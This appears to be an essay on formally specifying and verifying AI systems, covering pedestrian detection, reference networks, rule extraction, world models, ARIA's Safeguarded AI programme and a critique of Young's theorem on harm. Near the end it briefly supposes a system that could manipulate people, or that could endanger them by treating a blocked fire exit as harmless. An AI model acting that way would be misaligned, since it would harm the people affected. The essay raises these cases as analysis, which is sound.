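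A company can both train a model on broad values and run it behind a monitor. The monitor can enforce "look up a reservation before cancelling it" because each part of the rule corresponds to a tool call. No tool call matches OpenAI's value of care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

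## Specifications that depend on concepts nobody has defined

Self-driving cars raise the same problem as OpenAI's value of care. Take the rule that a car must stop when a pedestrian is ahead. If f is a network that turns a camera image x into a driving command, the rule is one line of logic:

for all x: if pedestrian(x), then f(x) = stop

A verifier can work with everything in this formula except "pedestrian". The network receives a small colour photograph as a list of about 150,000 numbers, and nobody has written down which lists show a pedestrian. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues asked what specification one could give a module that tells people from other objects. In their 2018 survey, they said that writing a specification for any task that imitates human perception is "very hard, if not impossible".

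A single image may not contain enough information to tell whether a real person is present. A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a van can produce the same pixels as a person standing there. A network that receives only this image can stop in both cases, but it cannot stop for the person and keep driving behind the van.

A definition can start from the scene instead of the pixels. Seshia and colleagues describe a scene s by the road users in it, their positions and other meaningful features, and a renderer R turns it into an image R(s). They use this to define a more meaningful kind of robustness, in which similar scenes must lead to similar outputs. The same approach could define "pedestrian": an image x shows one if some scene s contains a pedestrian and R(s) = x. This definition is exact, but it covers only images that the renderer can produce, so a person in a carnival costume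 counts as a pedestrian only if a programmer thought of including one.

### A second network as the definition

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use the example of a stop sign, which has no definition over pixels either. Their solution is to train a second network, g, to recognise stop signs, and to use it in the specification:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

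Both networks are formulas with known weights, so this has an exact meaning. The researchers needed only modest changes to the verifier Marabou to check such properties. With a pedestrian detector as g, a proof guarantees the following:

| Is a pedestrian ahead? | Output of g | What the car must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | "yes" | Slow down |
| Yes | "no" | Anything |
| No | "yes" | Slow down |
| No | "no" | Anything |

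The dangerous case is a pedestrian whom g misses. To exclude it, one would have to prove

for all x: if pedestrian(x), then g(x) = "yes"

This is the original specification with g in place of f, and "pedestrian" is still undefined. A third network could define it for g, but then somebody would have to verify that network. In a commentary, the German AI initiative appliedAI calls defining, training and verifying such reference networks a challenge in itself.

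The proof does establish that f can overlook a pedestrian only where g does. If g detects 99.9% of the pedestrians a car meets, f slows down for at least 99.9% of them. But engineers would have to measure that 99.9% by testing g on labelled images, and they could test f the same way. The method makes more sense if many manufacturers use the same g, because testers can then examine one network very thoroughly. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could provide such networks. A manufacturer with a g this reliable could also install it in the car and have the car brake whenever g returns "yes", which would satisfy the specification without any proof about f.

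If f and g learned from the same photographs, both may overlook people in wheelchairs, and the proof will still succeed. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training g on different data and preferably using a different architecture. In the extreme case, if g always returns "no", every f satisfies the specification.

Xie and colleagues tried the method on small networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. One property required f to return a class whenever g recognised it. The verifier found a counterexample for every digit network except one, where it ran out of time. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied the property, which the researchers attribute to the low resolution of the images, 16 by 16 pixels. The property would also hold if g never returned "yes", so these proofs mean little without evidence that each g recognises its sign.

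Xie and colleagues use the same idea for another undefined concept, the images that a network will receive in practice. Here g is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Autoencoders usually reproduce unfamiliar inputs badly, so the specification covers only images that g reproduces with a small error. With this restriction, the counterexamples for digit networks looked like digits instead of random noise, which makes them much more useful for finding faults. However, the specification now counts an image as familiar only if this particular autoencoder reproduces it well.

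### Rules read off the network

Another idea is to look for the missing conditions inside the network. In 2016, Seshia and colleagues suggested inferring a "likely specification" of a learned component from its behaviour. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, present a tool that does this with the values of a network's neurons:

1. It runs the network on many inputs and records the neurons' values in one layer, usually near the output.
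2. It trains a decision tree to predict from these values what the network will return, or whether the answer will be correct.
3. It turns paths through the tree into rules of the form "if these neurons have values in these ranges, the network returns this label".
4. It tests the rules on new inputs and can ask Marabou to prove them.

Here are three of the rules it found for a network that recognises handwritten digits. Precision is the share of new images matching a rule for which the rule's prediction is right. Recall is the share of all new images with the predicted outcome that match the rule.

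| Prediction | Matching training images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network correctly returns 2 | 917 | 94.7% | 18.4% |
| The network correctly returns 5 | 4,332 | 100% | 78.2% |
| The network returns a wrong digit | 54 | 80% | 30% |

The rule for wrong digits describes the network just as the other two do, but nobody would use it to specify what the network should do. The tool can distinguish correct answers from mistakes only because people labelled the images. If they had swapped the labels 5 and 6 before training, the tool could have found equally precise rules for the swapped answers. Marabou would not detect the swap, because it checks only which label the network returns.

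The proofs also cover less than the rules. The tool starts with a box around the training images that match a rule and uses Marabou to check whether every input in the box gets the predicted label. Inputs outside the box may also match the rule. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the box, if necessary to a single image whose label is already known. The procedure therefore always ends with a proof, but the proof may cover only that image.

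For the car, such a tool might find the rule "if neuron 4 is above 0.7, the car stops". Suppose neuron 4 responds to the stripes of a zebra crossing. The rule would then accurately describe a car that stops at crossings and hits people elsewhere. It would still be useful, because an engineer who understood it would know what was wrong. Gopinath and colleagues also use their rules to monitor networks in operation, and a monitor could send a person any images that match the rule for wrong digits.

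### Specifying effects on the world

Seshia and colleagues' own proposal is to specify the whole car instead of its vision. Their survey gives a formula for an automatic braking system:

always: if the car is moving, its distance from every obstacle is greater than Δ

This formula does not mention pedestrians or pixels, but the car's movements depend on how its network processes the camera's images. A proof therefore needs an account of which images the camera produces when an obstacle is near. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from such a formula, but they use these only to decide where to search for counterexamples. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) also evaluates vision components by the whole system's behavior, using simulated images. A search in a simulator can reveal failures, but finding none does not prove that none exist.

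Guaranteed safe AI, a research agenda from 2024, aims for proofs about the effects of AI systems in general. It has three parts, and the car in a crosswind from an earlier section already provides a small example of each:

| Part | Purpose | In the crosswind example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes mathematically how the system affects the world | The laws of the car's motion, with wind changes of at most 1 and sensor errors of at most 0.25 |
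| Safety specification | States which effects are acceptable | The car is never more than 3 units from the centre of the road |
| Verifier | Supplies a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model | Marabou and Agda |

The main objection is that the proof guarantees safety only if the world model is accurate. In the example, if the wind can really change by 1.1 instead of 1, the limit on the car's distance from the centre rises to 3.1 and the car may leave the road, although every step of the proof is correct. In city traffic, the world model would also have to describe how people move and what they look like to a camera. The definition of a pedestrian would then be missing from the world model instead of the specification.

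One reply is to make the world model cautious by including more than can happen. If it allows wind changes of up to 2, the car stays on the road as long as the network's output is within 0.25, rather than 1.25, of the ideal formula y − 2x. But if a model allowed a person to appear anywhere at any moment, only a parked car would count as safe. Seshia and colleagues warn that a very permissive model of rush-hour traffic would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

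Seshia and colleagues propose that the system check its assumptions while it runs. The car could measure the wind and slow down after a change of more than 1. This works only if the car can measure what the proof assumes and still has time to react. To check an assumption about pedestrians, the car would again need a pedestrian detector.

A more modest reply is that a written world model lets people see and test what the guarantee assumes, even if the model is wrong. Meteorologists can dispute the figure of 1 for the wind, but nobody can tell from a network's weights what wind it can handle.

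ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, is funding a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme originally aimed, in 2024, to demonstrate that frontier AI could be economically valuable in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. The plan included a team to develop the necessary machine learning, but ARIA stopped the selection shortly before applications closed (ARIA, 2025). Frontier models were improving so fast that the programme's leaders expected many of the required capabilities to arrive soon without a dedicated team.

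ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says the programme now concentrates on mathematical tools and their use in cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a planned platform for maintaining world models and specifications and checking certificates. ARIA hopes that fleets of AI agents will use such tools to model and verify critical systems. Software is a good place to start because a program, unlike a pedestrian, already has a machine-readable description, though someone still has to define what counts as secure.

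### Can anyone specify harm?

Harm is harder to define than "pedestrian", because people who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether someone was harmed. A network trained on people's judgements could replace g, but a proof would then cover only what that network classifies as harmful. Rules extracted from the network would describe its classifications, including the bad ones. A world model can predict the effects of an action, but the safety specification must still define which effects are acceptable.

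Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible, however much effort people put into it. The argument comes from information theory. Pick a situation at random, and let O be 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain O is, in bits. If a tenth of all situations are harmful, then

H(O) = −0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47

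Let V be the specification's verdict on the situation. The mutual information I(O; V) measures how much of the uncertainty about O disappears once we know V. Young's theorem states that I(O; V) is always less than H(O), so some uncertainty remains. In this notation, the proof goes as follows:

1. Harm is external to the specification. What is harmful does not depend on what anyone wrote down.
2. O therefore contains information that is missing from the specification.
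3. A complete specification would determine O, so I(O; V) would equal H(O).
4. This contradicts the claim that information is missing, so I(O; V) is less than H(O).

Step 3 is correct, but step 2 does not follow from step 1. Whether a whole number is even does not depend on any specification either, yet the rule "the last digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8" captures it completely. If "external" means that the specification does not determine what is harmful, step 2 is true, but step 1 already assumes the conclusion. Young compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about the territory. But O is only a yes or no for each situation, and a map can correctly show which side of a border every town is on.

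Young also argues from ambiguity. "Harm" can mean injury, distress or financial loss, and people weigh these differently. Young calls the entropy of this distribution of meanings "semantic entropy" and conjectures that if it is above zero, no formal system can guarantee alignment with the truth about harm. To support this, Young infers that H(O) is above zero and therefore greater than I(O; V). But H(O) can be above zero and still equal I(O; V), as in the earlier example of even numbers. If half the numbers are even, H(O) is 1 bit, and the rule about last digits fully determines which numbers are even, so I(O; V) is also 1 bit.

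Young's example of ambiguity is a system that must choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and one with severe injuries. Some people would want to minimise the worst injury and others the total injury. This disagreement is a real difficulty, but it doesn't support the theorem, which assumes that each situation has one correct classification. If no answer is correct, a specification can't be wrong in the theorem's sense. Somebody has to choose, as with the shop's conflicting refund rules, and can then state the choice exactly.

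Young proposes the ratio I(O; V)/H(O) as a measure of how well a system is aligned, with higher values being better. Suppose again that a tenth of situations are harmful:

| What the specification forbids | Harmful situations it permits | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the harmful situations | None | 1 |
| All harmful situations and equally many harmless ones | None | 0.57 |
| Exactly the harmless situations | All | 1 |

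The worst possible specification gets a perfect score, because reversing its verdicts gives the correct ones. The overcautious specification gets a low score even though it prevents all harm. So even if the theorem were true, it would not rule out a specification that prevents all harm but also forbids some harmless things. The rule that keeps vancomycin below a fixed concentration is partial in another way, because it prevents only one kind of harm, and it needs no general definition of harm.

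Young concedes that others could challenge the proof's assumptions about external reference, and that doctors manage without a complete definition of harm. The practical advice is to build systems that stay safe when their specifications are incomplete. This is sensible even without the theorem, because it requires only that people do not have a complete specification now.

*A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) gives two reasons for expecting this to remain so in many fields. The first is complexity, which it defines as the length of the shortest program that can check whether any given program meets the specification. It reports a conjecture that many tasks would need more than a million lines, and notes that the European Union's AI Act is 144 pages long and still far from formal. The length of the specification itself would be a better measure, because no program can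 decide for every program even whether it always returns 0. The second reason is disagreement, since we know little about which specifications people would prefer, and perhaps don't even know which we would prefer ourselves. Both are reasons not to count on having a complete specification soon, though they don't prove that one is impossible.

### Keeping human values out of the top level

Some formal-methods engineers instead see this complexity as a reason to try to keep human values out of the top-level specification, which people have to read and trust because no further proof supports it. A complicated specification usually makes both the system and its proof complicated. If the requirements can affect one another, 10 requirements produce 45 pairs to consider, and 100 produce 4,950. Human values are especially poor candidates for inclusion because they evolved without any pressure to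 be easy to describe to a computer.

A proof can remove a complicated part from the top-level specification, as an example from programming languages shows. If engineers prove that a controller written in C works correctly, people still have to trust a long definition of what C programs mean. If the engineers also verify the compiler, they can prove directly that the machine code produces the right signals. The definition of C is then only an intermediate step, and a mistake in it either makes the proof fail or has no effect on the signals. Similarly, an AI system could contain a detailed model of human beings, with a proof that the model helps the system achieve some simply stated goal. Seshia and colleagues' braking formula treats the concept of a pedestrian this way.

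Choosing the goal is the difficult part. Engineers can describe the right signals without mentioning C, but most of what people want from an AI system concerns people. Suppose the goal is to deliver parcels quickly, and the system's model of human beings wrongly treats a blocked fire exit as harmless. This mistake endangers the people in the building, but the proof still succeeds because a proof can expose only mistakes that affect the stated goal, and a blocked exit doesn't slow any delivery. Even an accurate model could do damage, because a system that understands people well can also manipulate them.

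Defenders of the approach could answer that good treatment of people would follow automatically from the right goal. The braking formula prevents one kind of harm this way, since a car that keeps its distance from everything while it moves does not drive into pedestrians. A system with influence over many parts of life would need a much broader goal, and someone would have to define good treatment before proving that it follows from that goal. People could instead judge informally whether it follows, as they judge whether any specification expresses what they want, but then no proof would cover that step.
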